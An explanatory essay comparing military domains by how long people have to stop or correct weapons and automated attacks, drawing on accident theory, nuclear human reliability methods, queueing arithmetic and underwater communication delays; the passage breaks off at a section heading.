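# Comparing military domains by the time they leave for human intervention

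## What an intervention window is

An intervention window is the time in which a person can stop or correct a weapon, or a chain of automated actions, before its effects become irreversible. Its length matters most in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them, but the idea applies equally to guided missiles and malicious software. The window's length varies greatly between war under water, in the air, in orbit and on computer networks.

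A torpedo travelling at 40 knots takes about 16 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, which gives the crew ample time to realise that it has fired at the wrong ship. Some torpedoes trail a thin wire through which the crew can steer them or shut them down. If the wire breaks or the torpedo has none, the crew can only wait, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. By contrast, an administrator can send a command to a computer infected with malware in a fraction of a second, but self-spreading malware can jump to new machines within seconds, before the administrator has noticed anything.

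Both situations have documented examples. The Harpy is an Israeli drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), a defence analyst then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, writes that the Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours and that its operators may have no way to recall one already in the air. Speed alone therefore does not determine whether people can intervene. Scharre also discusses the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. People supervised the market, at least in principle, but trading programs reacted to one another faster than any supervisor could follow. Analysts still dispute the cause of the crash, but by most accounts these programs deepened it.

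### Complexity and coupling

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of industrial accidents. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, advised the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, though rarely, no matter how hard their operators try to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents" and traced them to two properties of the systems.

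Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. On an assembly line, as Perrow explains in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the late stage can also affect the earlier one. Coupling is how directly and quickly one event brings on the next. The two properties vary independently. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, since a failure in one part immediately affects others. Universities are complex, but they are loosely coupled because they can replace an absent dean or reverse a bad decision.

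Several features make coupling tight. The steps depend on time; in Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999), they "cannot wait or stand by until attended to". They must follow a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people, and there are few substitutes beyond those the designers foresaw. Operators can still improvise a little. At Three Mile Island they used two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a reactor core, and one of them ran for days. Crews can improvise less with a missile in flight. If its designers gave it no recall link (a connection for aborting or redirecting it after launch), the crew cannot add one.

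Perrow's two properties both make it harder to intervene in time. Tight coupling shortens the time available, which runs from the first sign that something is wrong to the last moment at which a command can still prevent the effect (the point of no return), while complexity lengthens the time required to notice, understand, decide and get the command through. In Scharre's retelling of Three Mile Island, the cooling failures, the automatic shutdown and the operators' first responses all took place within 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open. Over half the core melted, but Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest.

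Perrow placed 23 kinds of system on a chart of complexity against coupling. Nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning are among the complex, tightly coupled systems, while "military adventures" are among the complex but loosely coupled ones. He placed them by judgement. The axes have no units, and his entry gives no procedure for locating a system on them. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected that the concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. Even well-known cases are disputed. Scharre treats the 2011 Fukushima meltdown as a normal accident, but Perrow said in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that it was not one.

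Later researchers have tried to quantify the theory. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the more complex versions harder to predict, observe and use. Five of his 15 mathematical measures of the system's structure correlated with those impressions. But all 15 describe how the parts interconnect and give little information about how much time an operator has, which is the aspect of coupling that matters most for intervention.

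Coupling also changes with circumstances. Some researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as tightly coupled systems that stay safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject the claim that these systems are tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. In war the same carrier has to weigh safety against the speed of operations. It would therefore be a mistake to give a whole domain of warfare one fixed place on Perrow's chart. Measuring the window in seconds, minutes or hours, for a particular attack under stated conditions, at least makes disagreements easier to check.

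### Damage potential and human control

Scharre carried Perrow's ideas over to weapons. He takes risk to be the probability of a failure together with its consequences, and the consequences depend heavily on the time between the failure and a person's corrective action. His term for the harm that a failing system can do in that time is damage potential. It depends on several other things as well:

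- the inherent hazard, meaning the task, the armament and the surroundings (a 2,000-pound bomb against a taser, a crowded street against an empty one)
- the speed of engagements
- the depth of the magazine, or how much ammunition the weapon carries
- its geographic reach

He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software against enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes with a narrow field of view. If its software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can hit it only if the radar lies in its path during that short flight. The Harpy, with the same fault, has hours and a wide area in which to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone that needs a person to approve each target would be about as limited as the HARM. A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could roam for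 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

A long flight therefore gives people time to change their minds if the weapon has a recall link, but without one, a shorter flight is safer because a fault has less time to harm someone. Scharre adds that identical weapons share the same flaws, so an armed force has to consider the combined damage that every copy in operation could do. If fifty drones share a flaw, a supervisor may have to stop all of them.

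How soon a person can act also depends on the form of control, and Scharre distinguishes three. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time, although its operators will eventually learn what it did. These categories don't depend on the machine's intelligence, and even a device as simple as a mine leaves the human out of the loop.

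A human on the loop who is nominally able to step in at any moment still needs time to receive the message, understand that something is wrong, and decide what to do about it. Scharre's example is a self-driving car. A brake and a steering wheel are useful to an attentive person in a slow car, but for an inattentive one in dense traffic at highway speed they offer "merely the illusion of control". The same holds for any supervisor slower than the machine, because the harm is done before they can use the controls. In markets, regulators have partly remedied this by building in slack through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. War has no regulator who could impose such a pause on both sides, so each force has to build in its own slack.

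Approval in advance also has weaknesses. The person may trust a wrong identification, as happened in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A human also may not improve a decision made in haste. Scharre gives the example of chess. In 2016, a person working with a computer could still outplay the computer alone, but with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected that people would need more time per move to contribute as computers improved. He therefore makes a modest claim for human supervisors. They often notice a failure only after it has caused harm, so their value lies in preventing further harm.

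In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the legal scholar McFarland derives two requirements for intervention from the laws of war. A person needs both enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect what the weapon does. McFarland also notes that armies have long tolerated weapons that don't fully meet these requirements, since nobody can steer some missiles in flight, and land and sea mines may lie unsupervised for long periods. Where a person cannot intervene later, control has to come earlier. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend limiting an autonomous weapon's targets, area and operating time, including mechanisms for deactivating it, and using it in places without civilians. Such limits reduce the potential damage even when no one can reach the weapon.

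### Domains, strike stages and the decision cycle

NATO recognises five domains of operations: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. For intervention, it helps to split the sea into surface and underwater, making six domains, because submerged weapons cannot use radio as freely as ships can. On land, terrain blocks signals and civilians are often nearby. In the air, weapons move fast but can usually be reached by radio unless an enemy jams the link. In space, a ground station may see a satellite for only part of each orbit. In cyberspace, effects can spread at network speed, though victims can sometimes restore what they lost.

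A strike in any of these domains passes through stages. American military doctrine names six, known as the kill chain: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, target it (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage it, and assess the result. Before engagement, a commander can stop the strike by withholding the order; afterwards, the commander can stop it only through a recall link. A Harpy drone changes the order of the stages, because its crew launches it before it finds its target. Boulanin and colleagues therefore see a core problem with weapons triggered by their surroundings: the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where.

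The observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, describes the same events from the decision-maker's point of view. John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, devised it. A fighter observes the situation, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, then observes again. Boyd held that whoever completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. Pursuing that advantage conflicts with keeping a usable intervention window, because a force that speeds up its own cycle also removes the pauses in which someone might have caught a mistake. A supervisor also has to complete a cycle before the weapon reaches the point of no return.

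### The four measures

An episode from the Kosovo war, which Scharre quotes from another analyst, includes everything that needs measuring. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130, a bomb that a weapons officer steers remotely using a camera in its nose, at a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer said the bomb was going into a field and steered it there.

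The officer had about nine seconds to understand the picture and decide. The link carried video good enough to recognise a church, and its latency (the delay between sending a message and its arrival) was short. A three-second delay on the command alone would have made it arrive too late. The bomb's flight set the deadline, which was absolute because no later command could have undone the explosion.

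| Measure | What it covers | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Latency; bandwidth, the amount of data per second, which decides how much a supervisor can see; whether a recall link exists | Physical calculation |
| Decision | Time to notice, understand and choose | Experiments on people, recorded timings, accident inquiries, war games |
| Flight | Time-to-effect, from launch or activation to the effect on the target | Physical calculation, recorded timings |
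| Reversibility | Recovery time, from disruption to restored service; infinite for deaths | Recovery records |

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Calculation gives firm lower limits on delay, but real equipment adds further delays. Volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will die if they hesitate. Designers of war games can vary the time available at will, but they also choose the rules. Inquiries examine real people under real pressure, but they start from cases that went wrong. Perrow complained that investigators who blame an accident on certain conditions never examine the plants where the same conditions caused no accident. The same bias would affect any estimate of human reaction times drawn only from disasters, because timely interventions seldom prompt an inquiry.

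## Theory of time available and time required

Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at safety tasks, has a way to measure an intervention window. Engineers developed much of the field for nuclear power plants, where operators may have to correct a fault before a reactor overheats. The same quantities, time available and time required, apply to a crew that has fired a missile at the wrong target, although an enemy makes them harder to estimate.

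### The margin

A fire in a nuclear plant can damage the cables the control room uses to run pumps and valves. Many American plants therefore rely on operators who walk to the equipment and work it by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge whether they would be fast enough, and its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) guides the reviewers who do this. Diagnosis time covers confirming the fire, locating it and deciding what to do. Implementation time, or execution time, covers fetching tools, reaching the equipment, operating it and checking that it worked. As with weapons, the time available starts at the first cue, such as an alarm.

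Time also passes before the cue. Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, includes it by starting from the system time window, which runs from the initial event to the damage, and subtracting the delay until the cue. Together these quantities give the margin:

- time available = system time window − delay until the cue
- time required = diagnosis time + execution time
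- margin = time available − time required

A weapon's system time window runs from launch to the point of no return, which comes before impact because a missile needs time to turn away. Execution time includes the latency of the link. The figures below describe an invented missile.

| Quantity | In a plant fire | Missile example |
|---|---|---|
| System time window | From the start of the fire to damage to the reactor | 180 seconds |
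| Delay until the cue | Until an alarm sounds or someone sees smoke | 120 seconds |
| Time available | The remainder | 60 seconds |
| Diagnosis time | Confirm, locate, decide | 25 seconds |
| Execution time | Fetch tools, walk, turn the valve, check | 15 seconds |
| Margin | Time left over | 20 seconds |

Waiting for a cue takes up two-thirds of the missile's window, so better warning can help more than faster decisions. Deciding five seconds faster would raise the crew's margin from 20 seconds to 25, while a sensor that revealed the mistake 30 seconds earlier would raise it to 50.

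A positive margin doesn't guarantee success. The NRC calls an action feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if the crew manages it only once in three attempts. It calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. Plants test their crews in demonstrations, which tend to run faster than the real event because there is no smoke in the corridors and the drill may leave out delays such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a colleague on the far side of the plant.

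In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of experts how much extra time would cover such delays, because it had found no data it could use directly. The exercise suggested a factor of two, so a crew that takes 40 seconds in a demonstration should have 80 seconds available. The NRC later abandoned the regulation it had wanted the figure for, and its guide mentions the factor without requiring it. By that standard the missile crew's intervention is feasible, but nobody has shown it to be reliable.

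### From a margin to a probability

SPAR-H, another method developed for the NRC, uses the comparison of available and required time to estimate the probability of error. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain that the analyst starts from a base rate. For a simple action such as pressing a button, the rate is 1 error in 1,000. For diagnosis, which in SPAR-H means all the thinking involved, it is 1 in 100, according to an online summary titled *SPAR-H*. The analyst then adjusts the rates for eight influences, including stress, training and available time, which has five levels.

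| Level | Margin | Time available for a task that requires 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | Under 40 seconds |
| Barely adequate | Zero | 40 seconds |
| Nominal | Small | Slightly over 40 seconds |
| Extra | Positive but smaller than the time required | Up to 80 seconds |
| Expansive | Larger than the time required | Over 80 seconds |

If time is inadequate, failure is certain. Barely adequate time raises the error rate for a diagnosis tenfold, to 1 in 10. Extra time lowers the rate, but on a strict reading, time for a diagnosis counts as extra only if the operator also has more than 30 minutes. The missile crew has 60 seconds, so an analyst would have to assign them nominal time. The two base rates then add up to an error probability of about 1.1 percent before any allowance for stress.

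Whaley and colleagues warn against relying on overly precise estimates. They consider it impossible to draw sharp lines between nominal, extra and expansive time. They also caution against counting one difficulty twice, which may happen when an analyst penalises a task for both complexity and shortage of time, since complicated tasks take longer.

### Why averages mislead

The SPAR-H levels compare a single required time with a single available time, but the time real crews need varies. Suppose the missile crew's required time follows a normal distribution with an average of 40 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds. The 60-second deadline is then 20/15, or 1.33, standard deviations above the average, so about 9 percent of interventions would come too late, despite an average margin of 20 seconds.

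The crew would need about 75 seconds to cut the share of late responses to 1 percent. With 80 seconds, which matches the panel's factor of two, the share would fall to 0.4 percent. These figures depend heavily on how much response times vary. If the average stayed the same but the standard deviation were 5 seconds, the crew would almost never miss the original deadline.

The time available also varies, because the cue may come earlier or later. If it averages 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the two times vary independently, the margin has a standard deviation of 25 seconds (the square root of 15² + 20²). The late share rises to 21 percent, although the average margin is still 20 seconds.

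A normal distribution also has a technical flaw here, since it assigns a small probability to negative times. Human response times tend to have a long tail on the slow side instead. The formula that Shalabi uses for nuclear crews allows for this:

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(T/T½)/σ]

T is the time left for thinking after execution time is subtracted, T½ is the crew's median response time, σ measures the spread of response times, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The missile crew has 60 − 15 = 45 seconds to think. With a median of 25 seconds and σ of 0.3, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.5 percent. With the same median and σ of 0.8, the rate is 23 percent.

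The NRC's newer method for estimating human error, described in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), uses this approach. In one application, the NRC compares a normal distribution of required times with a fixed 60 seconds available for a scenario in a confined space. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance for estimating the distributions of both time available and time required from published research, data and expert judgement. For most weapons there is no public equivalent, so any percentage for them depends heavily on the assumed spread of times.

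### What carries over to weapons

Several of the NRC's rules apply to weapons with little change. Its reviewers expect a cautious estimate of the time available, usually the shortest plausible one. They generally give no credit for a manual action that depends on equipment exposed to the fire. A military analysis would likewise give no credit for a recall link that the enemy is likely to jam.

The NRC also distinguishes between reactive and preventive actions. In a reactive action, the operator sees that something has gone wrong and works out a remedy. In a preventive action, the operator responds to the fire itself, without further diagnosis. A standing order to abort whenever the video link fails would similarly save the crew most of the diagnosis time, but it would also make them abandon some sound attacks.

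The biggest difference from fires is that an enemy can deliberately attack when a supervisor is busiest, send false data that delay the cue, or jam the command to abort. Such delays also tend to occur together, because jamming that obscures the situation lengthens diagnosis and may also hold up the command. A calculation that treats the delays as independent will therefore be too optimistic.

Rehearsal is also harder for armed forces. Plant crews practise on known equipment with written procedures, and the NRC wants them to repeat complex actions periodically. The NRC also has a list of things that slow people down in fires. An armed force can rehearse sending an abort command, but it can't rehearse responding to an unforeseen software fault or a tactic the enemy has kept back for the war.

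Plant operators also have a known goal, hot shutdown, in which the reactor has stopped and stays under control. Combat often has no such safe state. A ship's crew that aborts an interceptor because its target might be an airliner may let a real missile through. The crew has to weigh these two possible disasters, which takes time.

Finally, the NRC regards tens of minutes as a short time, but many weapons reach their targets sooner. When time is short and the task is complicated, the NRC acknowledges that its yes-or-no criteria may not be enough to determine whether people can do it. Nuclear practice therefore supplies good definitions and sensible rules of caution, but its error rates are weak evidence about a weapons crew with a minute to act.

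### Tempo

The margin as described so far assumes that one supervisor has one problem to handle. If a supervisor needs 40 seconds per case and a new case arrives every 30 seconds, each case waits 10 seconds longer than the one before. Shalabi therefore adds waiting time to responding time when signals arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

Suppose every case allows 60 seconds, as in the missile example. The supervisor settles the first case 40 seconds after it arrives, the second after 50 seconds, and the third after 60, exactly on the deadline. The fourth case arrives 90 seconds after the first, and the supervisor settles it 70 seconds later, which is too late. Every later case also misses its deadline while the pace continues. A test with one weapon at a time would not reveal this problem.

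The supervisor could help by skipping hopeless cases and starting on fresh ones, but someone who can handle 90 cases an hour when 120 arrive must still leave at least a quarter without a full review. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates how much review an automated system needs. In one example, the system is right 55 percent of the time, the reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the output they check, and the user wants 80 percent of the final results to be correct. The reviewer then has to check at least 85 percent of the output. If they check 75 percent, about 77 percent of the final results are correct.

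Queues also form when the supervisor is fast enough on average. If cases arrive at random, one every 50 seconds on average, a supervisor who needs 40 seconds for each is busy 80 percent of the time. Because random arrivals bunch together, the average wait is still 80 seconds under standard queueing theory, which is longer than the missile crew's margin of 20 seconds. An enemy would have good reason to make the bunching worse by attacking with many weapons at once.

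More supervisors can shorten the queue if the cases are separate. They help less if every case needs the same commander's approval or the same congested link. A fault common to many weapons may be easier to handle, provided one command can stop them all.

### Three windows

Up to three groups of people may want to intervene in the same attack, and each has its own clock.

The user's window, the one measured so far, is the time after launch when the user can still recall or redirect a weapon. If the weapon has no recall link, the user has no such window, however slow it is.

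The target's window is the time in which the people under attack can choose a response. They might evade, fire back, take shelter or decide that the object on their radar isn't a missile. The window starts at detection, which may come long after launch, and ends when no useful response is possible. A stealthy missile can leave the target almost no time even when its user has minutes. Short warning also gives the target a reason to rely on automated defences, which creates the new problem of supervising them.

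The time leaders have to halt an exchange runs from when they learn of an unintended or disputed attack until the next irreversible step, such as retaliation. The flight time of a single missile matters less than the pauses between strikes and the time needed to find out who did what. For example, leaders may still be able to prevent a war hours after a torpedo has sunk a ship.

A single figure for "time to intervene" would mix up the times available to a weapon's user, its target and the leaders. Once a torpedo without a guidance wire is launched, the user has no time to intervene, the target may have minutes, and the leaders may have longer still. A slower weapon generally gives both user and target more time, whereas a recall link helps only the user.

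### When effects are recoverable

For an explosion, the point of no return comes before the effect. If people can undo the effect, the deadline moves later. Suppose a jammer cuts a satellite link at noon. The people who depend on the link can manage without it for two hours, and they need 30 minutes to restore service after the jamming stops. Someone then has until 13:30 to switch the jammer off before serious harm begins:

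last moment to act = start of the disruption + tolerable outage − recovery time

How long an outage is tolerable depends on who is using the link. An office may be able to wait a day, while a pilot who needs the link to land in bad weather may not be able to wait at all. Losses can also build up before the deadline, so stopping the disruption at 12:10 is better than stopping it at 13:30. Even a reversible disruption can cause permanent harm, for instance if a government mistakes the loss of a warning satellite for the first move in an attack and retaliates.

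### The reference engagements

Asking the same questions about a fixed set of attacks makes the domains easier to compare. The seven attacks below cover all six domains. In each, the attacker's side learns after launch or activation that it has chosen the wrong target.

| Reference engagement | Domain | What the user would have to do in time | Effect if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed submarine fires a torpedo at a ship 20 km away | Undersea | Steer the torpedo away or shut it down | Irreversible |
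| A missile flies just above the waves towards a ship | Sea surface | Redirect or destroy the missile | Irreversible |
| A loitering drone searches for a ground target 15 km from its crew | Land | Call the drone off before it completes its dive | Irreversible |
| A fighter launches a missile at an aircraft 60 km away | Air | Redirect or disable the missile | Irreversible |
| A ground-launched interceptor climbs towards a satellite in low orbit | Space | Divert or destroy the interceptor before the collision | Irreversible |
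| A transmitter jams a satellite link | Space | Switch the transmitter off | Largely recoverable once the jamming stops |
| Self-spreading malware moves from one network to the next | Cyber | Stop the spread and isolate infected machines | Partly recoverable |

The drone counts as a land engagement, although it flies, because its crew and its target are on the ground. Space has two entries because jamming a satellite's signal is much easier to reverse than destroying the satellite. For the missile attacking a ship, the time available to the target matters as much as the time available to the user, since the ship's crew may not see the missile until late in its flight.

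### Other measures of control

Other authors have proposed measures that overlap with the intervention window. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, offers a test for lawyers and policy makers who have to decide whether a weapon is under "meaningful human control", a common demand in the debate over autonomous weapons that has no agreed definition. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would have them assess three things:

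- time, meaning the longest interval between the loss of human control and the weapon's last possible attack
- geography, meaning the size and character of the area in which the weapon may strike
- discernment, meaning how carefully the weapon distinguishes targets before it strikes

Control here means the ability to abort or divert the attack. A weapon that does badly on one or two of the factors must do well on the rest. A fire-and-forget air-to-air missile does well on time because it can chase its target for only a few minutes. Cook contrasts it with a planned American vessel that could reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact. Land mines do worst because they can stay active for decades and can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Cook would judge them less severely in a strip of land that civilians cannot enter.

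Cook's first factor measures how long people are without control of a weapon, and the intervention window measures how long they can still intervene. A torpedo with an intact guidance wire scores perfectly on Cook's factor, even if its crew would need longer than the torpedo's whole run to recognise a mistake. The margin accounts for the time the crew needs, but it does not measure how much harm a weapon could do once it is out of reach. Geography and discernment help to assess that harm. Cook assigns no weights or thresholds to the factors, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same weapon.

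Like McFarland, Cook points out that armies have long used weapons they cannot call back, and therefore opposes making the ability to abort a universal requirement. This is a fair objection to treating every weapon that leaves its user no time to intervene as unlawful, but it does not increase the time available.

The formula for "autonomy time" in Azevedo's paper concerns chains of AI models that check one another's work, for example in writing software. It estimates how long such a chain can run before the quality of its output drops below an acceptable minimum:

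autonomy time = (best achievable quality − minimum quality − loss due to complexity) / rate of decline

In a partly reconstructed software example, the best achievable quality is 0.86, the minimum is 0.75, and complexity subtracts 0.046. That leaves a buffer of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, the buffer lasts about 5.3 units.

The result is closer to how often a system needs inspection than to how long a person has to intervene. It assumes a steady decline, whereas a missile may switch from the right target to the wrong one in a moment. The model also assumes fixed error-catching rates and leaves out an enemy who adapts to the reviewer. In Azevedo's simulations, which rest on the same assumptions as the formula, autonomy time shrank in proportion to the rate of decline, as predicted, but the formula overestimated it by about 20 percent. The approach could help decide how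 often to inspect a fleet of drones whose software slowly becomes outdated, but it is of little use to a crew whose missile is already in flight.

Time to intervene is also useless without suitable controls. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls a system intervenable if its interface lets people observe the relevant part of an automated process, shows them what they can do about it, and lets them easily start, end and sometimes undo an intervention. Herrmann writes mainly about civilian AI and gives the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children might pause the car and let it continue once they have passed. The driver could also temporarily take the wheel or change the distance the car keeps from obstacles, after which the automatic system resumes.

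Each of these interventions takes more mental effort than the last, and probably more time. A weapon's crew may have time to press "stop" but not to steer by hand, and they hardly ever have time to adjust the targeting software. A loitering drone can circle while its crew thinks, but a missile in its final approach can't pause. Herrmann's interface requirements would shorten the time required to intervene, but they can't make the weapon's flight longer.

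### Two objections

Cook's examples support the idea that engagements may differ more within a domain than between domains. In the air, a fire-and-forget missile is beyond recall for minutes, while a Harpy drone is beyond recall for hours. On land, a mine can outlast the war it was laid for. If the table used a Harpy instead of a missile as its air engagement, air would look like one of the slowest domains.

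This objection rules out ranking the domains by a single average duration, but it is weaker against comparing the separate measures. Flight time depends mostly on speed and distance, which vary widely in every domain. Links depend more on the surroundings, such as seawater or a satellite's orbit, which impose the same limits regardless of who built the weapon. Reversibility depends more on the means of attack, as the two space engagements show. Because the seven engagements were hand-picked, they can show how such conditions affect the margin but not how much attacks within one domain typically vary, and they should not be read as averages.

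Another possible objection is that decisions don't always go through separate stages in order. Boyd's later diagrams of the observe-orient-decide-act cycle contain feedback between the stages, and a practised pilot may act without any separate moment of decision. People look for new information while they are deciding, and they sometimes start again. Adding up a time for each stage can therefore overestimate the total when stages overlap and underestimate it when someone starts again.

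This criticism does not invalidate the margin, because calculating it requires only the total time from the first cue to the arrival of the command. Researchers can measure that total without knowing what happened in between, but they have to decide which event counts as the cue. The F-15E crew over Kosovo had nine seconds if the cue was the clearer picture, and more if it was the first blurred image. An investigator who already knows about the church may see it in an earlier frame than the crew could have.

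A harder problem is that people adjust how quickly they decide to the time they have. Whaley and colleagues assume that operators can decide very quickly when they must, and therefore define the nominal time for diagnosis as the time needed for a systematic, thoughtful decision. The missile crew could probably press the abort button within two seconds of any alarm, but they need the 25 seconds of diagnosis to find out whether the alarm is right.

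## Calculated delays in reaching a weapon

The time required to intervene includes the time that messages spend travelling between a weapon and its crew. For any link, this delay is a sum of three terms:

link delay = wait for the next contact + distance / signal speed + message length / data rate

The wait is zero if the link is always open and infinite if the weapon has no receiver. If contacts come at regular intervals, a command issued at a random moment waits half an interval on average. The second term, the signal's travel time, depends on what carries the signal. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km/s, light in a glass fibre at about 200,000 km/s, and sound in seawater at about 1.5 km/s. The third term, the time to send the whole message, depends on the link's bandwidth.

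In many interventions, the weapon first sends evidence and the crew then sends a command. The calculations below assume that the evidence is a small compressed photograph of one megabit (a million bits) and that the command to stop is 200 bits, which leaves room for a code proving that the crew sent it. They leave out processing time inside the equipment, so the results are lower limits.

### Sound under water

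Seawater absorbs radio and light so quickly that signals travelling more than about 100 metres are usually sent by sound. Sound takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km, which radio covers in air in 0.03 milliseconds. At 10 kbit/s, a 1-megabit picture takes another 100 seconds to send, so a crew 10 km from the weapon has all of it after 107 seconds. A ship sailing at 20 knots moves about 1.1 km in that time. If the crew decided instantly, their command would reach the weapon 113 seconds after it took the picture.

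The data rate falls with distance because water absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*). The rates in the table come from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024), and the formula gives the delays.

| Distance | Data rate | Delay for the picture | Delay for the stop command |
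|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Up to 100 kbit/s | 11 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 km | About 20 kbit/s | 53 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 10 km | About 10 kbit/s | 107 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 100 km | Up to 1 kbit/s | 18 minutes | 67 seconds |

These rates are probably optimistic. The same survey gives only tens to hundreds of bits per second for the low-frequency modems with the longest range, and at 100 bit/s the picture would take almost three hours to send. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (Xu, Lou and Alouini, 2026) puts typical acoustic links at 1 to 10 kbit/s. Sources also disagree about range. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 20 km, far less than the range in the last row of the table.

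An upper limit on the rate follows from a standard formula that Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things*, apply to underwater links:

data rate = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A band of 5 kHz with a signal three times as strong as the noise allows 10 kbit/s. Doubling the rate in the same band would require a ratio of 15, or five times the signal power, which would make the transmission easier for an enemy to hear.

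Echoes and connection setup slow real links further. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, and in shallow water the echoes can trail the signal by more than 100 milliseconds, according to Omeke and colleagues. Modems may also have to wake each other and synchronise before they exchange data. At 10 km, a signal and its reply take 13 seconds.

Messages also get lost. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of three vehicles off La Spezia, Italy, in water about 100 metres deep. Adjusting their depth to suit the local sound conditions improved reception when the vehicles were about 1 km apart but made almost no difference at shorter distances. Depth can therefore affect whether a command arrives even at about 1 km, a tenth of the distance assumed above. A crew can partly make up for losses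 by repeating a stop command every second without waiting for a reply, since the command is short and receiving it twice does no harm. Repeating a picture takes far longer.

### Radio and light under water

Lower-frequency radio signals reach deeper into seawater. A signal loses about 63 percent of its strength over each "skin depth", which in seawater of typical conductivity is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. The skin depth is 25 cm at 1 MHz and 1.8 metres at 20 kHz, in the very-low-frequency (VLF) band that navies use for submarines. A powerful transmitter and a sensitive receiver can work through several skin depths. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) puts the practical limit for VLF at a few tens of metres.

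A submarine can receive VLF but not send it, because the transmitting antenna is too large to fit on board, as SlashGear's *How Do Submarines Communicate Underwater?* explains. Gast, writing about VLF transmitter design, gives 200 bit/s as a typical rate. At that rate the stop command takes one second, and the picture would take 83 minutes even if the submarine could send it. Furgolle adds that the long antennas make this kind of radio unsuitable for small underwater vehicles.

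Lower frequencies reach deeper but carry data even more slowly. The United States used to operate a transmitter at 76 Hz, where the skin depth is 29 metres. At a depth of 100 metres, about 3 percent of the signal's strength remains, while a VLF signal has practically vanished. *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*, by the Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare specialists, cites estimates of the data rate between 0.0001 and 1 bit per second. The 200-bit command takes more than three minutes at the highest rate and 23 days at the lowest. Such a system is useful only for very short codes with meanings agreed in advance, such as an order to come closer to the surface and listen for a longer message.

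Blue-green light, by contrast, carries data quickly but only over short distances. One commercial modem in the 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues sends up to 10 Mbit/s over up to 50 metres, enough to deliver the picture in a tenth of a second. But light typically carries only 10 to 20 metres in ocean water, and in murky coastal water it may fade within centimetres. A supervisor using light would have to stay close to the weapon. Some torpedoes trail a guidance wire because a physical line avoids these limits.

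### Surfacing and being found

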